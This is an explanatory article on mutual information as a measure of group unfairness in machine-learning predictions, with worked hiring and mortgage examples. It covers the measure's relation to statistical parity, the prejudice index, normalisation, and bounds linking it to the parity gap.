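# Mutual information between predictions and sensitive attributes as a measure of group unfairness, and its relation to statistical parity

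## Sensitive attributes, statistical parity and mutual information

Group fairness, in machine learning, is the question of whether a predictive model treats groups of people alike. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups being compared. Most measures of group unfairness take the difference between groups in some rate, such as the share of applicants who get a job. Another measure is mutual information, a quantity from information theory, which is the average amount an observer learns about a person's group from seeing the model's output. When mutual information is zero, the output gives no information about group membership, and the model satisfies a fairness criterion called statistical parity. When it is above zero, it can rank models in a different order than the difference in rates does.

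Let A be the sensitive attribute, Ŷ the model's prediction, and Y the true outcome, or label, that the model is meant to predict. In hiring, Y might be whether the applicant would do the job well. Ŷ can be a decision, meaning a final class such as hire or reject, or a numerical score that a firm compares with a threshold to reach a decision.

### A hiring example

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a firm, 500 from each of two groups, and the firm follows its model's decisions.

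| | Hired (Ŷ = 1) | Rejected (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Group 2 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The selection rate is the fraction of a group that receives the favourable decision, which is 60% (300/500) for group 1 and 40% (200/500) for group 2. The parity gap, Δ, is the absolute difference between the two rates, here 20 percentage points. The selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Firms with the same ratio can have different gaps. If a firm's selection rates were 6% and 4%, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the gap would be only 2 percentage points.

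With more than two groups, the convention is to take the largest difference and the smallest ratio between any two groups' selection rates. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online tutorial, applies both to a model trained on synthetic hiring data, where the selection rates are 22.6% for men, 14.9% for women and 10.8% for non-binary applicants. The largest difference is 12 percentage points and the smallest ratio is 0.48. Neither number identifies the two groups being compared or gives their selection rates, so the tutorial recommends looking at the rates as well.

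Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity or independence, is the condition that Ŷ is statistically independent of A. In symbols, for every prediction y and every pair of groups a and a′,

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′).

For a yes-or-no decision, independence means that the groups have equal selection rates, so the gap between the rates is zero and their ratio is one. Equivalently, the probability of each cell in the table equals the product of its row's and its column's probabilities. Half the applicants belong to group 1 and the firm hires half of all applicants, so under independence each cell would contain a quarter of the applicants, or 250 people. Each actual count differs from that by 50.

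The definition of statistical parity does not use the true outcome Y. This is a large part of its practical appeal, since a firm rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted the criterion. It also means that parity can hold for a model that predicts nothing. In their hypothetical mortgage example, a bank has 6,000 applications from experienced workers and 2,000 from young ones, so the group shares (π, the fraction of the population in each group) are 0.75 and 0.25. The base rates (the fraction of each group whose true outcome is favourable, here repaying on time) are 33% and 10%. At the example's initial operating point, the model selects 30% of each group, which is exact parity,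 but it also selects 30% of those who repay and 30% of those who do not, which is no better than selecting applicants at random.

Two other criteria use the true outcome. Equalized odds requires Ŷ to be independent of A given Y, so applicants with the same true outcome have the same chance of getting the job in every group. Predictive parity requires Y to be independent of A given Ŷ, so applicants who received the same decision are equally likely to do the job well in every group. When base rates differ, a model that is useful but imperfect generally cannot satisfy any two of the three criteria at once.

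### The four-fifths guideline

The best-known use of a parity measure outside research is an American rule of thumb about hiring. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and employers must then justify the selection procedure. In the hiring example, the ratio of the two groups' rates is 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold. With group 1 at 60%, group 2 would need a rate of at least 48%, or 240 hires instead of 200.

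A difference in selection rates that satisfies the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger difference may not if it rests on small numbers. For example, hiring three of five applicants from one group and two of five from another gives a ratio of 0.67, but with so few applicants this is weak evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) describes how the same body of law might apply to software. Meeting a parity metric does not guarantee compliance, however, since the metric is only "very loosely inspired" by the legal concept, according to *Group Fairness Metrics*.

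The Guidelines' standing as federal policy is now in doubt. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The office acknowledged that the Guidelines were "still in effect today". Its detailed objections are to the studies employers must produce to justify a test and to separate EEOC rules on affirmative action, and it does not discuss the four-fifths threshold. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. By October the EEOC's proposal to rescind them had reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The underlying statute has not changed,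 and private and state-law claims survive the opinion, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

### Entropy and mutual information

The four-fifths rule and the parity gap both compare selection rates directly. Mutual information instead measures how uncertain an observer is about the group of an applicant drawn at random from the 1,000, and how much seeing the decision reduces that uncertainty.

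Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability p as −log₂ p. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and a certain event has none. Entropy is the average surprise:

H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a),

where the sum runs over the groups. With two groups of equal size, H(A) = 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Unequal groups give less, because the observer can bet on the larger one. For the mortgage applicants, with group shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.811 bits.

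Now let the observer see the decision. Among the 500 people the firm hired, 300 belong to group 1, so the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.971 bits.

Among the 500 it rejected, the proportions are reversed, and the entropy is again 0.971 bits. The conditional entropy, H(A|Ŷ), is the average of these entropies, weighted by how often each decision occurs, so it is also 0.971 bits.

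Mutual information is the reduction:

I(A;Ŷ) = H(A) − H(A|Ŷ) = 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits.

The mutual information is small despite the 20-point gap because knowing the decision removes little of the observer's uncertainty about any one applicant's group. The observer's best guess is right half the time without the decision. Guessing group 1 for everyone hired and group 2 for everyone rejected raises that to 60%.

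The measure is symmetric, so I(A;Ŷ) also equals H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|A). Learning an applicant's group reduces uncertainty about the decision by as much as learning the decision reduces uncertainty about the group. The unit depends on the base of the logarithm, so a figure without its unit is ambiguous. Base 2 gives bits, and the natural logarithm, the default in most programming languages, gives nats. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the hiring example comes to 0.020 nats.

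### Distance from independence

The same number comes out of a different calculation, one that starts from the table itself. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is the average extra surprise for someone who expects Q when the truth is P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

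Let P be the actual table, with cell probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and let Q be the table under independence, with 0.25 in every cell. Then

D(P‖Q) = 2 × 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.25) + 2 × 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.25) = 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits.

This is the mutual information again, because I(A;Ŷ) is always the divergence of the actual joint distribution from the one in which A and Ŷ are independent. It also equals the average divergence of each group's selection pattern (60/40 or 40/60) from the overall pattern (50/50), weighted by group share.

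Swapping P and Q changes the divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the hiring example, the divergence is 0.0290 bits in the original order and 0.0294 bits after the swap. The difference is negligible here, but it grows as the distributions move apart, and the divergence becomes infinite if P gives some probability to an event that has zero probability under Q.

### Conditioning on the true outcome

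Conditional mutual information, I(A;Ŷ|Y), is what Ŷ still reveals about A, on average, to an observer who already knows Y:

I(A;Ŷ|Y) = H(A|Y) − H(A|Y,Ŷ).

To calculate it, one splits the applicants by true outcome, computes the mutual information within each group, and averages the results, weighted by group size. The hiring table alone is not enough to calculate the answer, because different splits can add up to the same totals.

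Suppose that 300 people in group 1 and 200 in group 2 would do the job well, and that the firm hires exactly those people. An observer who knows whether an applicant is suitable already knows the decision, so learns nothing more about the applicant's group from it. The conditional mutual information is therefore zero, even though I(A;Ŷ) is still 0.029 bits.

Suppose instead that each group has 250 suitable applicants, and that the firm decides as follows.

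| | Suitable, hired | Suitable, rejected | Unsuitable, hired | Unsuitable, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 225 | 25 | 75 | 175 |
| Group 2 | 175 | 75 | 25 | 225 |

The totals are the same as before, 300 hires and 200, but the selection rates are now 90% and 70% among suitable applicants and 30% and 10% among unsuitable ones. The mutual information is 0.047 bits within each half, so the conditional mutual information is also 0.047 bits, compared with 0.029 bits without conditioning. A rejection is stronger evidence that an applicant belongs to group 2 when the observer knows that the applicant was suitable. Conditioning on suitability can therefore raise the mutual information as well as lower it.

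### The data processing inequality

A model's output usually passes through further steps before anyone acts on it. For example, a firm turns a score into a decision, or a recruiter sorts the decisions into a shortlist. The data processing inequality implies that these steps cannot increase the output's information about the sensitive attribute A if they have no further access to A.

Suppose the hiring model sorts applicants into three score bands. Group 1 has 200 applicants in the high band, 100 in the middle and 200 in the low, while group 2 has 50, 150 and 300. The firm hires everyone in the high and middle bands, so it again hires 300 people from group 1 and 200 from group 2. An observer who sees the bands learns 0.091 bits about an applicant's group, mostly because 80% of the high band belongs to group 1. Seeing only the decisions reduces this to 0.029 bits, because they combine the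 high band with the middle band, where group 2 is the majority.

The reason lies in conditional mutual information. The pair of score and decision contains exactly as much information about A as the score does, because the decision follows from the score. It also contains the decision's information plus whatever the score still reveals to someone who knows the decision. In symbols,

I(A;score) = I(A;Ŷ) + I(A;score|Ŷ),

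or 0.091 = 0.029 + 0.062 in the example. The last term cannot be negative, so the decision can never carry more than the score. Random steps, such as drawing lots among the middle band, do not break the rule. Fresh information about A does. A recruiter who interviews the applicants in person can see things about them that the score left out, and the 0.091 bits are then no longer a ceiling on the final decisions.

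## Mutual information as a measure of disparity, and why zero means statistical parity

Kamishima, Akaho and Sakuma (2011), in *Fairness-aware Learning through Regularization Approach*, expressed statistical parity in information-theoretic terms and used it to train fairer models. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) described the measure more fully in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, where they called it the prejudice index.

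### The prejudice index

The 2012 paper illustrates the problem with census records that a classifier has to label as high or low income. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the data have high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points. In the predictions of a naive Bayes classifier (a simple probabilistic model) trained on these records, the gap grew to 34 points. It was still 28 points when the inputs didn't include gender, because the remaining features carry information about gender.

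Kamishima and colleagues use the word prejudice for a statistical dependence between the sensitive attribute A and either the prediction or the person's other features, X. They distinguish three kinds:

- Direct prejudice means that the model uses A itself, so that people with the same X can get different predictions.
- Indirect prejudice means that Ŷ and A are dependent, by whatever route.
- Latent prejudice means that X and A are dependent, even if this has no effect on the prediction.

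Indirect prejudice can exist without direct prejudice. For example, a lender that uses applicants' addresses but not their race may still reject one race more often if people of different races live in different areas. This is usually called red-lining, after the practice of drawing red lines on maps around neighbourhoods with many minority residents.

Direct prejudice can also exist without indirect prejudice. In the earlier example of a hiring model with three score bands, group 1 had 200 of its 500 applicants in the high band, while group 2 had 50 in the high band and 150 in the middle. Suppose the firm hires only the high band from group 1, but both bands from group 2. It hires 200 people from each group, so its decisions carry no information about group membership. But it hires middle-band applicants from group 2 and rejects them from group 1. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring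 indirect discrimination in machine learning*, regards such models as discriminatory, since two people who differ only in the sensitive attribute get different results.

Latent prejudice would arise if a firm hired people based on a typing test, on which both groups do equally well, but also recorded applicants' postcodes, which differ by group and do not affect who gets the job. Kamishima and colleagues note that few laws or regulations require removing this kind of dependence.

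The prejudice index (PI) measures indirect prejudice only. It is the mutual information between the predicted class and the sensitive attribute, in nats:

PI = Σ P(a,y) ln [P(a,y) / (P(a)P(y))],

where the sum runs over every combination of a group a and a prediction y. Like statistical parity itself, it leaves out the true outcome Y, which matters when the training labels are themselves suspect. A bank that used to refuse minority applicants without assessing them, for example, has records that reproduce its old decisions. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, make the connection explicit: to demand that Ŷ be independent of A is to assume that the labels may be unfair or unreliable.

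Later papers use the same quantity under other names. Hertweck and Räz (2022), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, call it the independence gap, and say it is of degree d when the mutual information is at most d. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, call it the statistical parity gap, which differs from the parity gap Δ despite the similar name. In one of their hiring examples, a model approves everyone in one of two equal-sized groups and nobody in the other, so Δ is 1 and the mutual information is 1 bit. In another, the decision matches the group 90% of the time. The selection rates are then 90% and 10%, so Δ is 0.8 but the mutual information is only 0.53 bits.

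The index has never been common. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) counted four uses of it or its normalised form. Mutual information in general has been used more widely, and *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) lists it with correlation among the statistical methods for quantifying fairness violations.

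### Why zero means parity

Mutual information is zero if and only if every group has the same distribution of predictions. This holds for any number of groups and possible predictions, as long as no group is empty.

Suppose first that the groups all have the same distribution, so that P(y|a) = q(y) for every group a. The overall distribution is a weighted average of the groups' distributions, and since these are identical, P(y) = q(y) too. Each cell of the table then has probability

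P(a,y) = P(a)P(y|a) = P(a)P(y).

The fraction inside the logarithm is therefore 1 in every cell. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the whole sum is zero.

The other direction needs one fact about logarithms: ln x is never more than x − 1, and the two are equal only when x = 1. Take x to be the fraction in the formula turned upside down, P(a)P(y)/P(a,y), which changes the sign of the logarithm. Then

−I(A;Ŷ) = Σ P(a,y) ln [P(a)P(y) / P(a,y)] ≤ Σ [P(a)P(y) − P(a,y)] ≤ 0.

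The sums run over the cells where P(a,y) is above zero. The probabilities P(a,y) add up to 1 over these cells. The products P(a)P(y) add up to 1 over the whole table, so they add up to at most 1 over these cells. This gives the last inequality, so mutual information is never negative.

Now suppose that I(A;Ŷ) = 0. Both inequalities must then be equalities. For the left-hand one this requires x = 1, and so P(a,y) = P(a)P(y), in every cell that occurs. For the right-hand one it requires the products to add up to exactly 1 over those cells. That leaves nothing for the empty cells, where P(a)P(y) must also be zero. So P(a,y) = P(a)P(y) everywhere in the table. Dividing both sides by P(a) gives

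P(y|a) = P(y)

for every group, which is statistical parity.

*Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan, 2020) reaches the same conclusion for numerical scores using Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions. The formula is the same except that an integral over scores replaces the sum over y.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Retiring ΔDP* that any measure of statistical parity should pass the test of this equivalence, meaning it should be zero if and only if parity holds. For yes-or-no decisions, the parity gap also passes, because a group's selection rate determines its whole distribution of decisions. Mutual information and the parity gap therefore agree on which sets of decisions are fair, though they can disagree on how unfair the others are. When the predictions are scores, the usual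 gap measures fail the test.

### An average of each group's divergence

The formula can also show how much each group contributes to the total. Write P(a,y) as the group share times the probability within the group, π_a P(y|a). The group share cancels inside the logarithm, leaving

I(A;Ŷ) = Σ π_a D(P(Ŷ|a) ‖ P(Ŷ)),

the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the groups' predictions from the overall distribution, weighted by group share.

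Suppose that 800 applicants belong to group 1 and 200 to group 2, and that a firm hires half of group 1 and a quarter of group 2. It hires 450 people, so the overall selection rate is 45%. The divergences, in bits, are

group 1: 0.50 log₂(0.50/0.45) + 0.50 log₂(0.50/0.55) = 0.007

group 2: 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.45) + 0.75 log₂(0.75/0.55) = 0.124

and the mutual information is 0.8 × 0.007 + 0.2 × 0.124 = 0.031 bits. Group 2 has only a fifth of the applicants but accounts for about 81% of the total. The overall rate lies close to the majority's rate, simply because the majority makes up most of the average, so the minority's treatment looks much more unusual. The benchmark in the four-fifths guideline is instead the highest group's rate.

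By symmetry, the same total also comes from the decisions:

I(A;Ŷ) = Σ P(y) D(P(A|y) ‖ P(A)).

Before seeing a decision, an observer gives an applicant an 80% chance of belonging to group 1. Of the 450 people hired, 400 belong to group 1, so the chance rises to 89% for someone who was hired. Of the 550 rejected, 400 belong to group 1, so it falls to 73% for someone who was rejected. These shifts correspond to divergences of 0.041 and 0.022 bits. Their average, weighted by how often each decision occurs, is again 0.031 bits.

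The measure can thus be read both as the average departure of the groups' treatment from the treatment of applicants as a whole and as the average amount that a decision reveals about a person's group. The second reading is close to privacy. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, links it to a principle that Dalenius proposed in 1977, under which a dataset should reveal nothing about an individual that one could not learn without it. But what a decision reveals in practice depends on what the observer already knows. An interviewer who has met the applicants learns nothing new about their sex from the list of hires, even though the groups' selection rates are just as unequal. The departure from average is therefore the more natural reading for a complaint about unequal treatment.

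Mutual information does not show which group does worse. If the two groups in the original hiring example exchanged selection rates, so that group 1 had 40% and group 2 had 60%, the mutual information would still be 0.029 bits. It would also stay the same if "hired" and "rejected" were swapped throughout the table. Žliobaitė's survey advises against using mutual information to measure discrimination partly because discrimination requires some outcomes to be better than others, and the measure has no sign to show who gets the better ones. The survey's other two reasons are that the measure is not linear in the amount of discrimination and that it is sensitive to imbalances in the data. Reporting the selection rates as well shows the direction of the disparity, but training a model on mutual information alone does not take that direction into account.

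### Normalising the measure

A mutual information of 0.03 bits is hard to judge without knowing how large it could have been. The prediction cannot remove more uncertainty about the group than there was to begin with, so mutual information is at most H(A). By symmetry, it is also at most H(Ŷ). Dividing mutual information by one of these entropies, or by a combination of them, gives a number between 0 and 1.

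Kamishima and colleagues divide by the geometric mean of the two:

NPI = PI / √(H(A)H(Ŷ)).

They describe PI/H(Ŷ) as the share of the prediction's information that comes from the sensitive attribute, and PI/H(A) as the share of the attribute's information that the prediction exposes. The normalised prejudice index (NPI) is the geometric mean of these two shares. Steinberg and colleagues divide by H(A) alone. Hertweck and Räz do the same when evaluating models, but train on the unnormalised measure.

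A value of 1 means something different under each normalization. If I(A;Ŷ)/H(A) = 1, then H(A|Ŷ) = 0, and the prediction determines the person's group. If I(A;Ŷ)/H(Ŷ) = 1, then H(Ŷ|A) = 0, and everyone in the same group gets the same prediction. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 1 only if both are 1, in which case all members of a group get the same prediction and no two groups share one.

The table compares the three for some simple cases. In the last one, the model gives scores instead of decisions. Two equally common scores occur only in group 1, and two occur only in group 2.

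| Case (groups of equal size) | I(A;Ŷ), bits | Divided by H(A) | Divided by H(Ŷ) | Divided by geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates of 60% and 40% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Selection rates of 10% and 2% | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.068 | 0.039 |
| Three groups: one all hired, two all rejected | 0.918 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Two groups, each with two scores of its own | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

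With three groups, a rejected person could belong to either of two groups, so dividing the mutual information by H(A) gives only 0.58, even though the firm decides entirely by group. This is the highest value any yes-or-no rule can reach on three groups of equal size, so a reader who takes 1 to be the worst case would underestimate the disparity.

The first two rows show that the choice of divisor can reverse a ranking. The firm with rates of 10% and 2% has the lower mutual information, and its value is still lower after dividing by H(A), but higher after dividing by H(Ŷ) or the geometric mean. Because this firm rejects nearly everyone, its decisions contain little information, and a larger share of that information concerns the applicant's group. H(A) depends only on the data, so dividing by it never changes the order of two models on the same dataset. H(Ŷ) varies between models, so dividing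 by it can change their order.

H(A) is also a better denominator when the prediction is a continuous score. The entropy of a continuous variable is useless as a denominator because it can be negative and changes with the units of measurement. H(A) has neither problem because the sensitive attribute is still a category. Steinberg and colleagues studied regression, where the predictions are numbers such as prices or loan amounts.

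None of these denominators accounts for how much discrimination is possible at a given selection rate. In one simulation from Žliobaitė's survey, the protected group makes up 90% of the population and 90% of all decisions are favourable. Discrimination is at its maximum when everyone in the small group is approved and all the rejections fall in the large group, whose selection rate drops to 89%. The mutual information is then 0.016 bits, and since both entropies are 0.469 bits, all three normalised values are 0.03. Žliobaitė prefers a measure that would be 1 in this case, the difference in selection rates divided by the largest difference possible at that overall rate. Whether a value near zero is wrong here depends on the question being asked. The small group receives every possible advantage, but a typical member of the large group still has an 89% chance of approval.

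It is unclear how unfair a value such as 0.3 is under any normalisation. Hertweck and Räz call the philosophical meaning of values between 0 and 1 "an open question", and claim only that lower values are closer to parity. With normalisation by H(A), a value of 0.3 means that the prediction removes 30% of the uncertainty about a person's group. But it does not follow that 0.3 is three times as unfair as 0.1, or that a disparity below some level is acceptable. Hamman and Dutta's example, with selection rates of 90% and 10%, comes to 0.53, about the middle of the scale, although few people would consider a gap that large only moderately unfair.

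### Parity of decisions, of mean scores and of scores

The amount of mutual information depends on whether Ŷ stands for the score or the decision. Suppose two groups are the same size. In group 1, half the people have a score of 0.4 and half have 0.6. In group 2, half have 0.1 and half have 0.9. The mean score is 0.5 in both groups. A firm that hires everyone with a score above 0.5 takes half of each group, so its decisions satisfy statistical parity and carry no information about A. But the groups have no score in common, so anyone who sees a person's score can tell which group they belong to. The score therefore carries 1 bit of information about A, which is the maximum for two groups of equal size.

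Other thresholds give other results:

| Threshold | Selection rate, group 1 | Selection rate, group 2 | I(A;Ŷ) for the decision, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 50% | 0.311 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 50% | 0.311 |

Group 1 has the higher selection rate at the low threshold, and group 2 at the high one. For scores between 0 and 1, a group's mean score equals its selection rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The mean scores are equal because group 1's lead of 50 points at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4 cancels its deficit of 50 points between 0.6 and 0.9.

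Charpentier calls equality of the whole distribution of predictions "strong" demographic fairness and equality of the means alone "weak". The strong version implies the weak one, but not the reverse. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) uses "strong demographic parity" to mean that the score is independent of A.

The data processing inequality shows what the strong version guarantees. If the firm applies the same threshold t to everyone, the decision Ŷ_t is a function of the score alone, so

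0 ≤ I(A;Ŷ_t) ≤ I(A;score).

When the score carries no information about A, the mutual information between the decision and A must also be zero. By the equivalence proved above, the groups then have equal selection rates at every threshold. This is no longer guaranteed if the firm sets a separate threshold for each group, because the decision then depends directly on A.

Parity at a single threshold does not imply that the score is independent of A. In the example, decisions made at a threshold of 0.5 carry no information about the group, but decisions made at 0.3 carry 0.311 bits. Parity at every threshold does imply independence, because the share of a group above each threshold determines the group's distribution of scores, so if those shares always match, the distributions do too. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) starts from strong demographic parity for this reason, and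 then relaxes it.

When the score does carry information about the group, the inequality still sets an upper limit on how much the decisions can carry, and a threshold can come very close to that limit. In the example with three score bands, the score carries 0.091 bits about the group, and the decisions carry 0.029 bits when the firm hires the top two bands. If the firm hired only the high band, its selection rates would be 40% and 10%, and the decisions would carry the full 0.091 bits. This is because the middle and low bands have the same mix of groups, so telling them apart adds no information about the group.

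The same discrepancy between means and distributions occurs in real models. Han and colleagues trained neural networks on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Adding a fairness penalty to the training objective cut the difference in mean scores by 95%, from 25.9 percentage points to 1.3, but the difference in selection rates fell only from 21.8 points to 15.6. The area between the two groups' score distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 2 when they do not overlap, fell from 0.99 to 0.81.

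Steinberg and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated data. They gave two groups scores with different variances, a difference that comparing expected scores can miss. Their estimate of the mutual information, divided by H(A), was 0.082. For scores they generated fairly, it was −0.003, which is zero apart from estimation error.

As Kamishima and colleagues computed it in 2012, the prejudice index itself has this weakness. They calculated a group's probability of a favourable prediction by averaging the model's probabilities over the group's members. The index is then the mutual information between A and a class drawn at random for each person, with the model's score as the probability. It depends on the scores only through the groups' means, so it is zero for the two groups whose scores are 0.4 or 0.6 in one and 0.1 or 0.9 in the other.

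A firm that uses a threshold, however, does not draw its decisions at random, so equal mean scores do not ensure equal selection rates. In an example from Han and colleagues, one group has five people, four with a score of 0.4 and one with 0.9, and the other has six people who all score 0.5. Both means are 0.5, so the index computed from averaged probabilities is zero. But if everyone with a score of at least 0.5 gets the job, the selection rates are 20% and 100%, and the mutual information between decision and group is 0.62 bits.

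Kamishima and colleagues addressed the problem in 2017 by distinguishing model-based independence from actual independence. Model-based independence holds if classes follow the model's probabilities. Actual independence takes account of the fixed rule that turns probabilities into decisions, and of model bias, the difference between the true distribution and the closest one the model can represent. Their 2012 method had aimed only at model-based independence, and when they modified it to aim at actual independence, its decisions were much fairer.

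Whether to measure the information in the decisions or in the score depends on how the score is used. If a firm applies one fixed threshold and nobody else sees the scores, applicants are affected by the parity of decisions, not by information left in the score. Han and colleagues argue that thresholds often move. For example, the numbers of university places and applicants change from year to year, and a doctor may lower the threshold for a diagnosis because of a patient's family history. A parity gap of zero at the old threshold may not stay at zero when the threshold moves, so it is safer to measure the information in the score.

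Mutual information is also a demanding measure, because it depends on whether scores differ between groups and not on how far apart they are. If everyone in one group scored 0.500 and everyone in the other scored 0.501, the mutual information would equal the full H(A), just as it would with scores of 0 and 1. Han and colleagues consider this invariance a virtue, since a measure of fairness should not change when someone rescales the scores. But they also propose a measure without it, the parity gap averaged over all thresholds. That average is 0.001 for scores of 0.500 and 0.501, 0.3 for the example where one group scores 0.4 or 0.6 and the other 0.1 or 0.9, and 1 for scores of 0 and 1. With two groups of equal size, the mutual information is 1 bit in all three cases.

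## How the amount of mutual information relates to the size of the parity gap

For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the parity gap and the mutual information are zero together. Above zero, the gap does not determine the mutual information, but it confines it to a range:

2π(1−π)Δ² ≤ I(A;Ŷ) ≤ Δ·H(A),

where π is either group's share of the population and the information is in nats. In the hiring example, with groups of equal size and selection rates of 60% and 40%, the range runs from 0.020 to 0.139 nats, or from 0.029 to 0.2 bits. The actual value, 0.029 bits, is at the very bottom.

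### The lower bound

The lower bound comes from Pinsker's inequality, which relates the Kullback-Leibler divergence to the difference between two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision with selection rates p and q, it is

D(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)².

To see why, hold q fixed and vary p. At p = q, the divergence and its slope are both zero. Its second derivative is 1/[p(1−p)], which is at least 4 because p(1−p) is at most 1/4. The curve 2(p − q)² also has zero value and slope at p = q, and its second derivative is exactly 4, so the divergence is never below it.

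Mutual information is the average of the two groups' divergences from the overall selection rate, weighted by group share. If group 1 has share π, the overall rate lies (1−π)Δ away from group 1's rate and πΔ away from group 2's. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each group gives

I(A;Ŷ) ≥ π·2(1−π)²Δ² + (1−π)·2π²Δ² = 2π(1−π)Δ².

The constant in Pinsker's inequality depends on how one measures the difference between distributions. *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and runs from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no decision, this distance is the parity gap, Δ. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) uses the full sum, the L1 distance, which runs from 0 to 2. Its lower bound for two equal groups is one-eighth of the squared L1 distance. Since the L1 distance is 2Δ here, this bound equals Δ²/2, the same as the formula above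 with π = 1/2. Confusing the two distances changes the bound by a factor of four.

### The upper bound

The upper bound comes from splitting each group's decisions into a part that both groups share and a part that they don't. In the hiring example, the firm hires at least 40% of each group and rejects at least 40%. So 80% of each group's decisions follow a common pattern, half hires and half rejections. The remaining 20% are all hires in group 1 and all rejections in group 2. In general, the unshared part is a fraction Δ of each group's decisions.

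The firm would have the same selection rates if it made its decisions by drawing lots as follows. With probability 1 − Δ, an applicant would enter a common pool, where the firm hires at the same rate from both groups. With probability Δ, the applicant's group alone would determine the decision.

Suppose an observer sees both the result of the lots and the decision. The lots alone reveal nothing about the applicant's group, because the odds are the same for everyone. If the applicant went into the common pool, the decision reveals nothing about the group either. Otherwise, the decision reveals the group completely, and the observer gains H(A) of information. The observer therefore learns Δ·H(A) on average, and someone who sees only the decision cannot learn more than that.

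With yes-or-no decisions, mutual information reaches this ceiling only when the gap is 0 or 1. In between, the observer cannot tell which hires came from the common pool. For even groups and a 20-point gap, the highest possible value is 0.108 bits, when the selection rates are 20% and 0%, against a ceiling of 0.2. A third outcome can close the difference. If the firm puts 80% of each group on a waiting list, hires the rest of group 1 and rejects the rest of group 2, the mutual information is exactly 0.2 bits. (*Lectures on Entropy* gives equality only for distributions that are identical or do not overlap at all, which is right for two outcomes but not for three.)

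The same argument works for scores, with the total variation distance in place of the parity gap. Melbourne, Talukdar and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* and applied it to pairs of normal distributions. If two equal groups have normally distributed scores whose means are one standard deviation apart, the total variation distance is 0.38. This distance is the largest parity gap any decision rule based on the score could produce, and the score carries at most 0.38 bits of information about the group.

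The product of a gap and H(A) also appears in a result about the information lost by enforcing parity. In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020) studied how much information about the true outcome Y is lost when data are transformed to be independent of the group A. If the original data determine both Y and A exactly, the smallest possible loss is the difference in base rates multiplied by H(A). One way to achieve this minimum is to keep the true outcome for the part that the groups share and withhold it for the rest.

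In the earlier mortgage example, the base rates were 33% and 10%, and the group shares were 0.75 and 0.25. If the applications had been enough to predict repayment perfectly, independence would have reduced the predictions' information about repayment by 0.23 × 0.811 = 0.19 bits, out of the 0.85 bits of uncertainty about repayment. If young workers had made up only 1% of applicants, the loss would have been 0.02 bits. Zhao and colleagues explain that a model can then reach independence by making more errors on the small group, which hardly affect the average error.

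### Small gaps

When the gap is small, a simple approximation gives the mutual information itself. The divergence between two nearby rates is about (p − q)²/[2q(1−q)], so, in nats,

I(A;Ŷ) ≈ π(1−π)Δ² / [2p̄(1−p̄)],

where p̄ is the overall selection rate. If one codes group membership and the decision as 0 or 1, the squared correlation between them is

r² = π(1−π)Δ² / [p̄(1−p̄)].

Mutual information is therefore about r²/2 nats, or 0.72r² bits, where r is the correlation. In the hiring example, r is 0.2, so the approximation gives 0.020 nats, which is correct to three decimal places.

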